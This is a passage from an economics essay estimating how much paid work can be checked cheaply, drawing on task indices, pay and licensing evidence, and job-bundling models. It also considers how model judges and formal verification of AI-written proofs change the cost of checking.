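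Other missing tasks may be chores that nobody thought worth listing, and these could be very easy to check. When Wang and colleagues recalculated AI exposure with the new lists, some estimates rose and others fell, so there is no standard correction. Suppose O\*NET covers 79% of work, the same share as it covered of the reports, and 30% of that work is checkable by some stated threshold. The overall checkable share is then 24% if none of the unlisted work is checkable and 45% if all of it is. If 10% of the unlisted work is checkable, which seems more plausible, the overall share is 26%.

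Even a complete list of tasks would have only one row per task, covering everyone who does it. In a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers within most occupations and tasks used generative AI. People doing very similar work evidently differ a lot in how they do it, and they may also differ in how easily they can check it. An accountant whose employer scans every receipt can check a claim faster than one who must search a filing cabinet.

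The list is also American. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which compares how far workers in different countries could hand tasks to AI agents, found only 193 O\*NET statements that mainly concern skilled farm, forestry and fishery work, though a large share of workers in poor countries do that work. Replacing O\*NET with the European Union's database of skills reduced the study's main cross-country estimate from 7.23 to 4.66. An estimator shouldn't apply a US share to Kenya or Vietnam without checking what work people there do.

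### Two routes to 15%

Two sets of published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of all paid work in the US that can be checked cheaply. Each can give an answer of about 15%.

One set comes from the verification scores in the RL Feasibility Index, which run from 1 to 10. Counting a score of 7 or more as checkable is an arbitrary but reasonable threshold. In the first version, 59.3% of tasks were digital, and the 75th percentile of their verification scores was 6. No more than a quarter of the digital tasks could therefore have scored 7 or more:

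0.593 × 0.25 = 14.8% of all tasks, at most

The median was 4, so no more than half scored 5 or more. Lowering the threshold to 5 therefore raises the ceiling to 29.6%.

The revised version by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink changes the meaning of these numbers. Digital tasks are now 56.1% of the list, and their verification scores have a median of 5 and a 75th percentile of 7. At least a quarter of digital tasks score 7 or more, so 14.0% is now the minimum share of all tasks that do. The maximum is 28.1%, because no more than half of digital tasks can score above the median. If the threshold is 5 instead, at least 28.1% of all tasks pass.

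The work hardly changed between the two versions, but the new scores are typically one point higher, so an estimate of at most about 15% became one of at least about 14%. Counting the tasks directly in the public data would avoid the need for these bounds, but the count would still depend on which model rated the tasks.

These are also shares of rows. If digital work accounted for 70% of pay instead of 56.1%, and at least a quarter of that pay still went to tasks scoring 7 or more, the minimum would rise from 14% to 17.5%.

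The other calculation starts from pay. In Acemoglu's data, exposed tasks account for 20% of the wage bill, and 72.6% of that goes to easy-to-learn tasks:

0.20 × 0.726 = 14.5% of all pay

The similar results don't confirm each other, because they use different units and select different work. One is a share of task statements and the other a share of dollars. A task such as proving a theorem can be checked cheaply but is hard to learn, so one measure might include it and the other exclude it. Two sets that each contain about 15% of work could be identical or have nothing in common, and the totals don't show how much they overlap.

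The intermediate steps suggest that the methods disagree, and the two products are similar because the differences happen to cancel out. The index starts with a large group of digital tasks and, in the first version, rates at most a quarter of them as checkable at 7. Acemoglu starts with a small group of exposed tasks and classes nearly three quarters of them (72.6%) as easy. Applying the index's quarter to Acemoglu's exposed tasks gives 5%, while applying his 72.6% to all the digital tasks in the index gives about 41%.

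Acemoglu's 14.5% depends as much on the definition of exposure as on how easy the tasks are. His 20% for exposure is near the bottom of the 15% to 66% range in Bouquet and Sheffi's data. Using their half-credit figure of 41% with the same easy share would give about 30%, though the easy share might well be different in that larger group.

### Physical work

Both calculations leave out most physical work, for reasons unrelated to checking. A supervisor can see at a glance whether a floor is clean, a shelf is full or a wall is painted, and two supervisors would usually agree.

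Some physical work is much harder to check, and the difficulty can change a lot during a job. Inspecting wiring takes minutes before the plasterboard goes up, but could take a day afterwards because the inspector has to open the wall. A roof's faults may not show until the first storm. The quality of a nurse's care depends partly on what the nurse noticed during the night, which no one else saw.

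No study has timed checks on a representative sample of physical tasks, so any figure for the share that meets the threshold is an assumption. Physical tasks make up 43.9% of the tasks listed in the revised index. If half of them meet the threshold, they would add 22 percentage points, raising the share of all tasks that meet it from 14–28% to 36–50%.

The addition would be smaller as a share of pay. Bouquet and Sheffi's figures imply that manual tasks account for about 29% of labour. If manual work is paid at the same rate as other unexposed work, it accounts for about 23% of pay, and half of it would add 11 points. This is only approximate, because their definition of manual work differs from the index's definition of physical work.

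Whether to include physical work depends on the purpose of the estimate. It should be included when estimating how much of all paid work people can check cheaply. If the aim is to predict which jobs software agents will learn next, physical work should be reported separately, at least until robots are cheap and reliable enough to practise physical tasks.

### What pay, licences and fraud reveal about checking

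Employers and customers had to deal with work of uncertain quality long before AI, and the arrangements they chose are evidence of what they could check. When an employer can count good output, it can pay for output. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite Glass, a US company that moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same workers installing more windscreens, and most of the rest from changes in who worked there. Piece rates could have encouraged careless work, but a badly fitted windscreen tends to leak or break soon after, and the company knew who had installed it. The installer had to replace it without extra pay.

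Piece rates are therefore good evidence that someone can check the work cheaply, while other kinds of performance pay are weaker evidence. *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality* (Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent, 2009) counted an American job as a performance-pay job if the worker ever received a bonus, a commission or a piece rate in it. By the 1990s, more than two fifths of the jobs in its sample of male household heads met this definition. Pay in these jobs followed workers' skills more closely than in other jobs, which suggests that employers were measuring real differences between workers.

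That doesn't make two fifths an estimate of the checkable share. A bonus can depend on a manager's opinion or on a good year for the whole company. A commission shows that the employer can count sales, but not that the customers bought the right product. The figure also misses plenty of easily checked work that is paid by the hour. A factory that controls the speed of its assembly line has little need for piece rates. Employers may also avoid piece rates when a job includes other duties that they can't count, which the next section covers.

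Occupational licensing checks the worker instead of the work. A patient can't easily judge a surgeon's technique, so the state requires a degree, supervised practice and an examination. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) estimates from a 2008 survey that 29% of US workers needed a government licence to do their jobs.

The licensed share is an unreliable estimate of the hard-to-check share. Licences protect existing workers from competition as well as protecting buyers who can't judge the work. Louisiana has long licensed florists, though a customer can see whether the flowers are fresh. Licensed jobs also include many tasks that are simple to check, such as counting tablets in a pharmacy. And many jobs with hard-to-judge results, such as chief executive and management consultant, require no licence.

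Buyers have the most trouble judging what economists call credence goods, whose quality can remain unclear even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before buying it and the taste of tinned fish after eating it, but a patient who recovers from an appendix operation still doesn't know whether the appendix needed to come out. Car repair has the same problem, because the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair.

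*Health Services as Credence Goods*, by Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020), reports a field experiment in which a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Zurich. Of these dentists, 28% recommended treatment. Some may have been trying to make money and others may have honestly disagreed about the tooth, but a real patient would have had no way to tell.

An expert can often check a credence good when the buyer can't. For example, a pathologist can examine a removed appendix, and a second mechanic can inspect the part that the first one replaced. A hospital may therefore be able to check work that its patient can't. An estimate of the checkable share should state who does the checking and include the cost of hiring them, which an employer may already pay but a household usually doesn't.

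These pay arrangements are more useful for testing task scores than for estimating a share of all paid work. If an occupation commonly pays piece rates but has low verification scores, the scores are probably wrong. Hourly pay in an occupation with high scores is weaker evidence of an error, since there are many reasons to pay by the hour.

The table lists the main estimates and proxies. Only the first four rows are attempts to measure the checkable share or something close to it. The fifth row adds an assumption about physical work.

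| What counts | Share | Weight | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification score of 7 or more, first RL Feasibility Index | At most 15% | Every task once | O\*NET tasks; physical tasks count as failures | Time and cost of checks; physical work |
| Verification score of 7 or more, revised index | 14–28% | Every task once | Same | Same |
| Verification score of 5 or more, revised index | 28–56% | Every task once | Same | Same, and a 5 may still require costly expert review |
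| Exposed and easy to learn, Acemoglu | 14.5% | Pay | US wage bill; unexposed work counts as failures | Most physical work; tasks that are hard to do but easy to check |
| Revised index at 7 or more, plus half of physical tasks | 36–50% | Every task once | All O\*NET tasks | Evidence for the assumed half |
| Execution, Gan | 68% | Core tasks count double; every occupation once | 798 US occupations | Whether anyone can check the output |
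| Performance pay, Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent | Over 40% | Jobs | US male household heads, 1990s | Checkable work paid by the hour; bonuses based on opinion |
| Licence required, Kleiner and Krueger (a sign of work that is hard to check) | 29% | Workers | US, 2008 | Unlicensed work that is hard to judge; licences that only limit competition |

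## Jobs that mix checkable and uncheckable tasks

The shares in the last section describe tasks, or the pay attached to them, but employers hire people to do whole jobs. If 30% of work is checkable, three jobs in ten could consist entirely of checkable tasks while the rest contain none, or every job could be 30% checkable. AI that did all the checkable work could replace three workers in ten in the first case. In the second, it would not fully replace anyone, and its effect on employment would depend on how firms rearranged the remaining tasks.

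The spread of scores in the RL Feasibility Index gives a rough idea of how much jobs mix checkable and uncheckable tasks. In the first version of the index, the standard deviation was 25.8 points across tasks and 15.2 across occupations. In the revision by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the figures are 28.9 and 18.5. If each job contained only one kind of task, the two figures would be equal. If tasks were assigned to jobs at random, 20 to a job, the standard deviation across jobs would be about 6.5 (28.9 divided by the square root of 20). Squaring the revised figures suggests that differences between occupations account for roughly 41% of the variance in task scores, and differences between tasks in the same occupation account for the other 59%.

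As in the first version, though, most of the variance across tasks (about 80%) comes from the gap between physical tasks, which score zero, and digital ones. The fall from 28.9 to 18.5 therefore mainly shows that many jobs mix physical and digital tasks, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also explain. It is much weaker evidence about how many jobs mix easy-to-check and hard-to-check digital tasks. Researchers could measure that by calculating the spread of verification scores among each occupation's digital tasks.

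Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 scores of tasks' suitability for machine learning show the same pattern. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, but few, if any, had only suitable tasks. The reported standard deviation of 0.596 within occupations is hard to reconcile with the 0.31 reported across all tasks, because tasks in the same occupation can't on average vary more than tasks in general. The 0.31 and the 0.11 across occupations are safer to use, and they imply that nearly 90% of the variance was within occupations.

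### A ten-hour job

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on a small company's year-end work. Seven hours go on matching records and preparing the accounts, which meet the looser threshold from the first section (a checking-cost ratio of at most 0.3 and agreement of at least 70%). The other three go on advising the owner, which doesn't meet it. An AI model can now do the first part. The accountant's remaining time is

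hours left = 3 + 7 × (r + k)

where r is the time needed to review the AI's work, as a fraction of the original seven hours, and k is the fraction of those hours that the accountant has to repeat in order to give good advice.

| Case | r | k | Hours left | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks separate cleanly and a program does the checking | 0 | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| The accountant reviews the AI's work | 0.25 | 0 | 4.75 | 52.5% |
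| The accountant reviews it and also has to repeat much of it | 0.25 | 0.6 | 8.95 | 10.5% |

The job is 70% checkable in every row. The review time in the second row is close to the 0.27 that Patwardhan and colleagues measured for professional documents. The third row allows for what people learn by doing the work. The accountant might notice while matching payments that the company's largest customer is paying a week later every month. The finished accounts can be correct without making this obvious, so an accountant who sees only the accounts may miss it or have to go back through the records. If k reached 0.75, using AI would save nothing.

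In the three cases, a firm that had 100 accountants would need 30, 48 or 90 of them to do the same amount of work. If lower prices doubled the number of clients, it would still need 95 in the second case.

### Paying for what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks encourages the worker to neglect the others. If the firm pays the accountant a bonus for each set of accounts, the accountant can earn more by spending one hour on advice instead of three, and the clients may not notice for years.

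One solution is to pay a flat salary, which is why some jobs with a lot of countable work have no piece rates. Another is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in a second, and to offer strong incentives only in the first.

Firms therefore had a reason to separate checkable tasks before AI existed. Where they kept a mixed job anyway, separating the tasks may well have been expensive. But a small firm may not have had enough bookkeeping to fill a full-time job. AI removes that obstacle, since a model can do seven hours of work for one firm and then move on to another.

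Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same theory to the work that remains after machines take over the measurable tasks. The accountant's employer could once treat careful accounts as a sign of careful advice. When a machine does the accounts, the employer has to rely on noisier evidence, such as whether clients stay, so a bonus depends more on luck. Workers may want higher pay to accept that risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't test this implication of the theory.

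### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centers on the cost of separating a job's tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task, or do that task alone while a person does the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and leaves the worker a narrower job. Workers then lose out unless customers buy much more when the price falls. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong. AI then improves the worker's performance, and the worker keeps the whole job and more of the revenue.

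*The task is not the job*, from Luis Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, describes three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer may call about a simple bug that turns out to be a serious account problem, so the firm can't tell in advance whether to send the call to a machine or a person. The second is learning across tasks, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is joint output. If AI drafts a document that a person signs, and it turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to say who caused the mistake, but clients and regulators want somebody to be responsible.

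Accounting contains both kinds of bundle. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that computers would automate accountants and auditors. The US now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show 5% growth by 2034, but a 6% fall in the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Silicon Continent attributes the difference to bundling, because clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants also interpret tax law for a particular client and take legal responsibility. The figures fit the theory, but they are forecasts, and the forecasters may have had similar ideas about which work computers can do.

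Online booking has already separated the search for flights from the rest of a travel agent's job, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Silicon Continent concludes that the surviving agents kept the strong part of the job. Some of the increase could also come from low-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

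Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu develop the argument in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports. A clean job, the opposite of a messy one, consists of a single verifiable task that the worker repeats many times. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports that Garicano's example of a clean job is truck driving, since other people load the truck and choose the route, and that his example of a messy job is managing a bank's relationships with small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager needs to know the research well enough to use it in a meeting. The book's test for a messy job is whether the rest of the job stops working when one task is removed.

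Garicano expects the part of the economy based on clean, verifiable tasks to stay at a few percent of jobs, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). This is far below most of the task shares in the last section, but both could be right, because a messy job can include clean tasks. His estimate is a judgement, and he acknowledges there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive.

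### When one poor task spoils the rest

The value of doing one task well can also depend on how well the others are done. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models this by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together. If each of ten tasks is done to 99% of full quality, the product has about 90% of its full value. If one task falls to 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, the product has about 46%.

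*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses this idea to study what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker's time is fixed, so automating one task leaves more time for the others, and the worker does them better.

Suppose the accountant's accounts have a quality of 0.95 and three hours of advice have a quality of 0.6, so the service has a quality of 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. An AI model prepares slightly worse accounts, at 0.90, but the accountant can now spend all ten hours on the advice and raise its quality to 0.9. The quality of the service rises to 0.81, about 42% better, while the accountant works as long as before. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting the hours that AI could save can be misleading, since the firm may use the time to improve the product instead of cutting staff.

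Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up individual tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks complement each other in this way. The same criticism applies to the checkable share, which is also a simple sum. They also show that even if AI improves smoothly, firms may profit from automation only when they automate several tasks at once. Adoption could then look slow for years and speed up suddenly.

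The multiplication is an assumption that suits some jobs better than others. A wrong figure in the accounts can ruin the advice based on it, but a teacher who fills in the attendance register late can still teach a good lesson. Protection for workers may also not last. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on AI and jobs, Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm can credibly threaten to automate the whole job.

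### One check for several steps

The second row of the ten-hour table assumes that review time grows in proportion to the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a case in which it doesn't. A job is a sequence of steps, and AI can do several steps in a row, which they call a chain. A person checks only the result of the last step, and the AI starts the chain again if the result is wrong. The expected human time is

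time for a chain = time to prompt and check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that AI gets one step right.

Suppose the accountant's seven checkable hours consist of seven one-hour steps, each of which takes 15 minutes to check. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, then counting repeats, checking every step takes about 1.8 hours and checking only the last step takes about 21 minutes. Checking only the last step therefore cuts the whole job from 4.8 human hours to 3.4. If AI gets each step right only 70% of the time, the full sequence fails so often that checking only the last step takes 3 hours, compared with 2.5 for checking every step. Checking only the last step takes less time when the success rate per step is above about 72%.

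The order of the steps also matters, even when the share that suits AI stays the same. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps. AI succeeds 70% of the time on two of them, which each take a person 8 units of time to do and 6 to check. It succeeds 30% of the time on the other two, which each take 6 units to do and 3.5 to check. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the two steps that AI does better are next to each other, AI can do both before a person checks the result, and the total falls to about 24 units.

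A chain can include a step that would take less human time if a person did it by hand. In another of their examples, AI succeeds only 30% of the time at the middle step of three, but stopping the chain there would mean doing a time-consuming earlier step by hand. Giving each step to a person or AI, whichever needs less human time for it, takes 35.4 units, while a single chain takes 15.6. Nobody checks the middle step separately, so the difficulty of checking it doesn't matter. This is another reason why the checkable share isn't a ceiling on what AI can do.

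Checking a chain of AI steps only at the end works only if that check reveals mistakes from earlier steps. Demirer and colleagues consider that longer chains may take longer to check, and their argument holds if the extra checking takes less work than doing the added step by hand. Hidden mistakes are a more serious problem. In their main example, AI finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a person checks the report. If the AI used sales figures from the wrong year, the report could still look fine. Chains are safer for a ledger, because it must match the bank balance however many steps produced it.

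The evidence for chains comes mainly from records of how people use Claude, matched to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model order each occupation's tasks. Tasks with recorded AI use came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in random arrangements. In a separate catalogue of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order, the average run was 1.16 steps, also longer than expected by chance, but long chains are still rare.

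Whether people use AI for a task also seems to depend on whether they use it for neighbouring tasks. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before or after. That is a substantial difference, since only 13% of O\*NET tasks had recorded AI use. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference once the comparison allowed for the type of occupation or activity.

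They then tested whether scattering AI-suitable steps through a workflow reduces AI use. In the catalogue of business processes, among workflows with the same share of suitable steps, those with the steps more scattered had less AI use. In the O\*NET data, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The order of steps is more reliable in the catalogue, but its AI labels come from matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4% of its steps had recorded AI use.

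None of these tests shows that chaining causes the pattern. People may use AI for adjacent tasks because the tasks are alike in ways that the comparisons don't account for. The Claude records also don't show when anyone checked the output, so a run of two tasks may have involved two checks.

### Splitting jobs

The case that firms will eventually split mixed jobs starts from Ronald Coase's explanation that firms exist because coordinating work through a market is costly. Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano and his co-authors apply this reasoning to a single job. One person does several tasks because passing work between specialists is expensive. AI can make that cheaper by, for example, summarising what the last person did and writing the documentation for the next. A bundle of tasks that is strong today may therefore become weak.

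Larger savings also justify more reorganisation. In the ten-hour example, if a firm could move from the third case to the second by redesigning its records so that late payments stand out, it would save 4.2 hours per client, or $210 at $50 an hour. A firm with 1,000 clients would recover a redesign cost of $500,000 in about two and a half years. A firm with 20 clients would need more than a century to recover it, but a software company could do the redesign once and sell it to many small firms.

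Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that standardised interfaces between tasks can cause sudden rather than gradual reorganisation. A ledger is an interface of this kind, because an accountant can use it without having written it. Tasks that are easy to check are probably also easy to hand off, because both are easier when the output contains everything the next person needs to know. If so, checkable tasks should be easier than average to separate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

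The opposing argument is that some bundles of tasks are too expensive to split. A Chinese customer service firm that Wu visited had used its own specialised AI model for two years and still needed people to recognise what callers weren't saying and to prevent embarrassing disputes. A senior manager there said switching between AI and people would cost too much. Silicon Continent also argues that somebody must have the authority to settle matters that no contract covers, and that an AI system can't be sued or fired if it decides badly. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but not necessarily for as many hours as before. One accountant can sign accounts for many clients if reviewing them is quick.

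Radiology is the usual example of a job that survived AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. There are now more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Chicago Booth Review points out that reading scans is only part of the job, and that an ageing population needs more scans. The shortage therefore doesn't show how much of the work AI has taken over, since demand for scans could have grown faster than AI reduced the work.

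The evidence that reorganisation matters is better. Garicano and Paul Heaton studied US police departments that adopted computerised crime mapping in the 1990s and 2000s. Owens reports that departments that installed the technology without reorganising saw no improvement in crime rates or in the number of crimes solved. Those that also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results did improve.

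It is too early to tell whether AI will make jobs narrower or broader. Demirer and colleagues tested only the part of their theory that takes existing jobs as fixed, because firms and workers haven't had enough time to change them. Their model doesn't predict which will happen. Easier hand-offs favour narrow jobs, but if AI does the parts that need special training, one person can cover more of the work.

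Splitting jobs can also hurt workers who keep theirs. Garicano and his co-authors find that productivity rises most when firms break up jobs, but that pay can fall as workers crowd into the tasks AI can't do. A strong bundle may protect only senior staff. In Gans's model, the top job can survive while the less expert workers who used to do the automated task lose theirs. If a junior colleague had been doing the accountant's seven hours of record matching, the accountant's job might look safe even though the junior colleague's had been eliminated.

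### From checkable work to hours saved

An estimator can allow for bundling by applying the ten-hour formula to the whole economy:

share of hours saved = checkable share of hours × (1 − r − k)

Here r and k are averages over all the checkable hours. Suppose 30% of hours are checkable under the looser threshold and AI can do all of that work. If half of those hours resemble the second case in the table and the other half resemble the third, r averages 0.25 and k averages 0.3, so AI saves 13.5% of all hours, less than half the checkable share. Chains would reduce r, and better records or hand-offs would reduce k.

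Researchers have measured r for some kinds of work, but k is largely unknown. An accounting firm could measure k with a small trial in which its accountants prepare the accounts themselves for a random half of clients and review accounts prepared by AI for the other half. The firm would then compare how long the advice took and have experienced accountants judge its quality without knowing which group each client was in. Time spent going back through the records would count towards k. If the advice was worse for clients whose accounts were prepared by AI, the accountants should have repeated more of the work.

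## How the checkable share changes as AI improves

In the ten-hour job, reviewing the AI's accounts took a quarter of the time needed to prepare them, because a person had to read them. If another AI model could do most of that reading, some tasks that now miss the threshold for cheap checking would meet it, and the checkable share of paid work would rise. The share could also fall, because people still do most checking outside software and mathematics, and they may become scarcer, more expensive or less skilled. An estimate of the share should therefore state its date as well as the threshold it uses.

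### Model judges

The most general way to make checking cheaper with AI is to use a model judge, an AI model that grades outputs. Developers usually give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a memo on whether a company can dismiss an employee, the criteria might include whether the memo applies the right notice period and mentions the employee's pending complaint. An expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can then apply it to thousands of similar memos for little more than the cost of running the model.

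Outside mathematics and code, AI judges still make far more mistakes than this allows. GDPval's automated grader was less reliable than a single expert, and in 2026 the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Claude did better when Gan had it score task statements, but classifying a sentence is much easier than finding a fault in a finished floor plan.

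A judge that accepts too much can still reduce the number of projects a client has to inspect. Without a judge, a client who wants one acceptable project from GPT-5.5 has to inspect an average of 16 (1 divided by 0.0625). If the judge screened the projects first and never rejected a good one, the client would inspect about three. But this saving shrinks as the models that do the work improve. If 80% of projects were acceptable, the client would inspect an average of only 1.25 without a judge, and screening could never bring that below one. To reduce checking much further, the judge has to be reliable enough to replace the client's own inspection.

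Cunningham thinks that language models may be better at judging papers for academic journals than at writing them. He is replying to Ryan Briggs, who predicts that readers with too much to read will rely more on a researcher's reputation, which would hurt newcomers most. Cunningham argues that AI pushes readers towards reputation by making polished papers easier to produce, but also helps them judge the work itself by making its quality easier to observe. An unknown mathematician can already convince people with a correct proof, and an unknown economist might in future be able to convince them through the quality of the work.

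Cunningham also predicts that authors will attach AI-completed checklists to their documents, and he advises people to ask models for a way to verify their answers. He offers the comparison between referees and authors as a possibility but doesn't test it.

### Formal verification

Software is the clearest case of AI making a check cheaper. In formal verification, somebody writes a precise specification of what a program must do, then a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models because nonsense from a model does no harm. The checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again.

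Writing such proofs used to take an enormous amount of expert work. The usual example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code. At 220 working days a year, that is half a day of expert work for each line of code. If writing the kernel took two person-years, the checking-cost ratio was about 10.

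Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but no person has to read them because a program called Rocq checks them.

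The two projects are not directly comparable, because the new proofs cover much less. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires. The new proofs started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. These proofs also assume simplified models of a particular processor and of Linux.

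Mathematics had a similar change in 2026. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked for 11 days, largely by itself, to write a version that a computer can check. A mathematician can easily confirm that Claude proved the right thing because the theorem fits on one line, unlike a description of what most software should do.

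### What a proof leaves unchecked

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong. An image library could be proved never to crash and still turn every photograph upside down. This is a logic bug, meaning the software breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The paper describes four ways of using language models to look for them, of which the simplest worked best. The model has to judge what the software should do, so the check is again only as reliable as that judgment.

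The specification can also be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI writes programs and proves them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, even though its creators had approved every one. A program could be proved correct against one of those specifications and still do the wrong thing.

Even a correct specification may be incomplete. On kirancodes.me, a programmer describes a file-compression program with a proof that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but it would save no space. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, recounts that an AI agent then ran the compression program 105 million times with tools that look for memory errors. The agent found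 no memory errors in the program itself, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. At least one was in the runtime, the supporting software the program depends on.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to writing specifications and modelling the software's environment. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write and its specification takes an expert three hours to write and check. Even if the proof takes no time, the ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.3. Writing the specification may still be worthwhile, since stating precisely what software should do often exposes mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus mention an Anthropic manager who asked Claude to do this for one of the company's products and got 16 sets of bug fixes.

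Cheap proofs probably have only a modest effect on the checkable share of all work for now. If writing software accounted for 4% of all pay, and cheap proofs made a quarter of that work newly checkable, the share would rise by one percentage point. Reliable model judges for ordinary documents could have a much larger effect, because far more people write documents than software.

### When AI can do more than people can check

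*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the opposite possibility, in which AI's ability to do work grows faster than people's ability to check it. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's pay × delay before the truth is known / expert's experience

Catalini, Hui and Wu include the wait for a result in the cost of checking because they assume that a checker remains responsible until the result is known. A sales forecast is therefore expensive to check in their model, even though comparing it with actual sales takes a minute. Experts check faster as they gain experience, but the cost can still rise if their pay increases faster than their speed.

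The verifiable share is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage and whose results a person can verify for less than the verification budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples below are illustrative.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Reconciling a ledger |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a corporate strategy, once AI can do it cheaply |
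| Human artisan | No | Yes | Painting a wall |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Caring for a patient overnight |

Whether the verifiable share rises or falls in this model depends on what it is a share of. The paper defines it as a share of all tasks, but its calculation of the risk from unverified work treats it as a share of the work given to AI. Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal size, and people can afford to verify 30 of them both now and later.

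| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people can afford to verify | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks AI can do cheaply | 20 | 90 |
| Tasks that meet both conditions | 15 | 28 |
| Verifiable share of all tasks | 15% | 28% |
| Verifiable share of AI's work | 75% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could do more verified work and much more unverified work while the checkable share stays at 30%. So a forecaster can expect unverified AI work to grow quickly without believing that any task has become harder to check.

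Several of the model's results follow from its assumptions. AI eventually does every task cheaply because the simplified formula divides each task's difficulty by computing power, with no lower limit on the cost. People remain the bottleneck because the formula for verification cost doesn't include computing power. The verification budget is also a choice. If a law made firms pay for the harm their AI systems cause, firms would have reason to spend more on checking, and more tasks would count as verifiable without a change in technology.

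### Shared blind spots

The most important assumption is about AI systems that check other AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* considers this case separately and allows the cost of an AI check to fall as computing power grows, so the measured verifiable share rises. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this apparent gain can be false, because a checker may miss the same mistakes that the producer makes. They represent this problem as a penalty on AI checking, which they assume is much greater than one but don't estimate from data. Their pessimism about AI checking therefore comes from that assumption.

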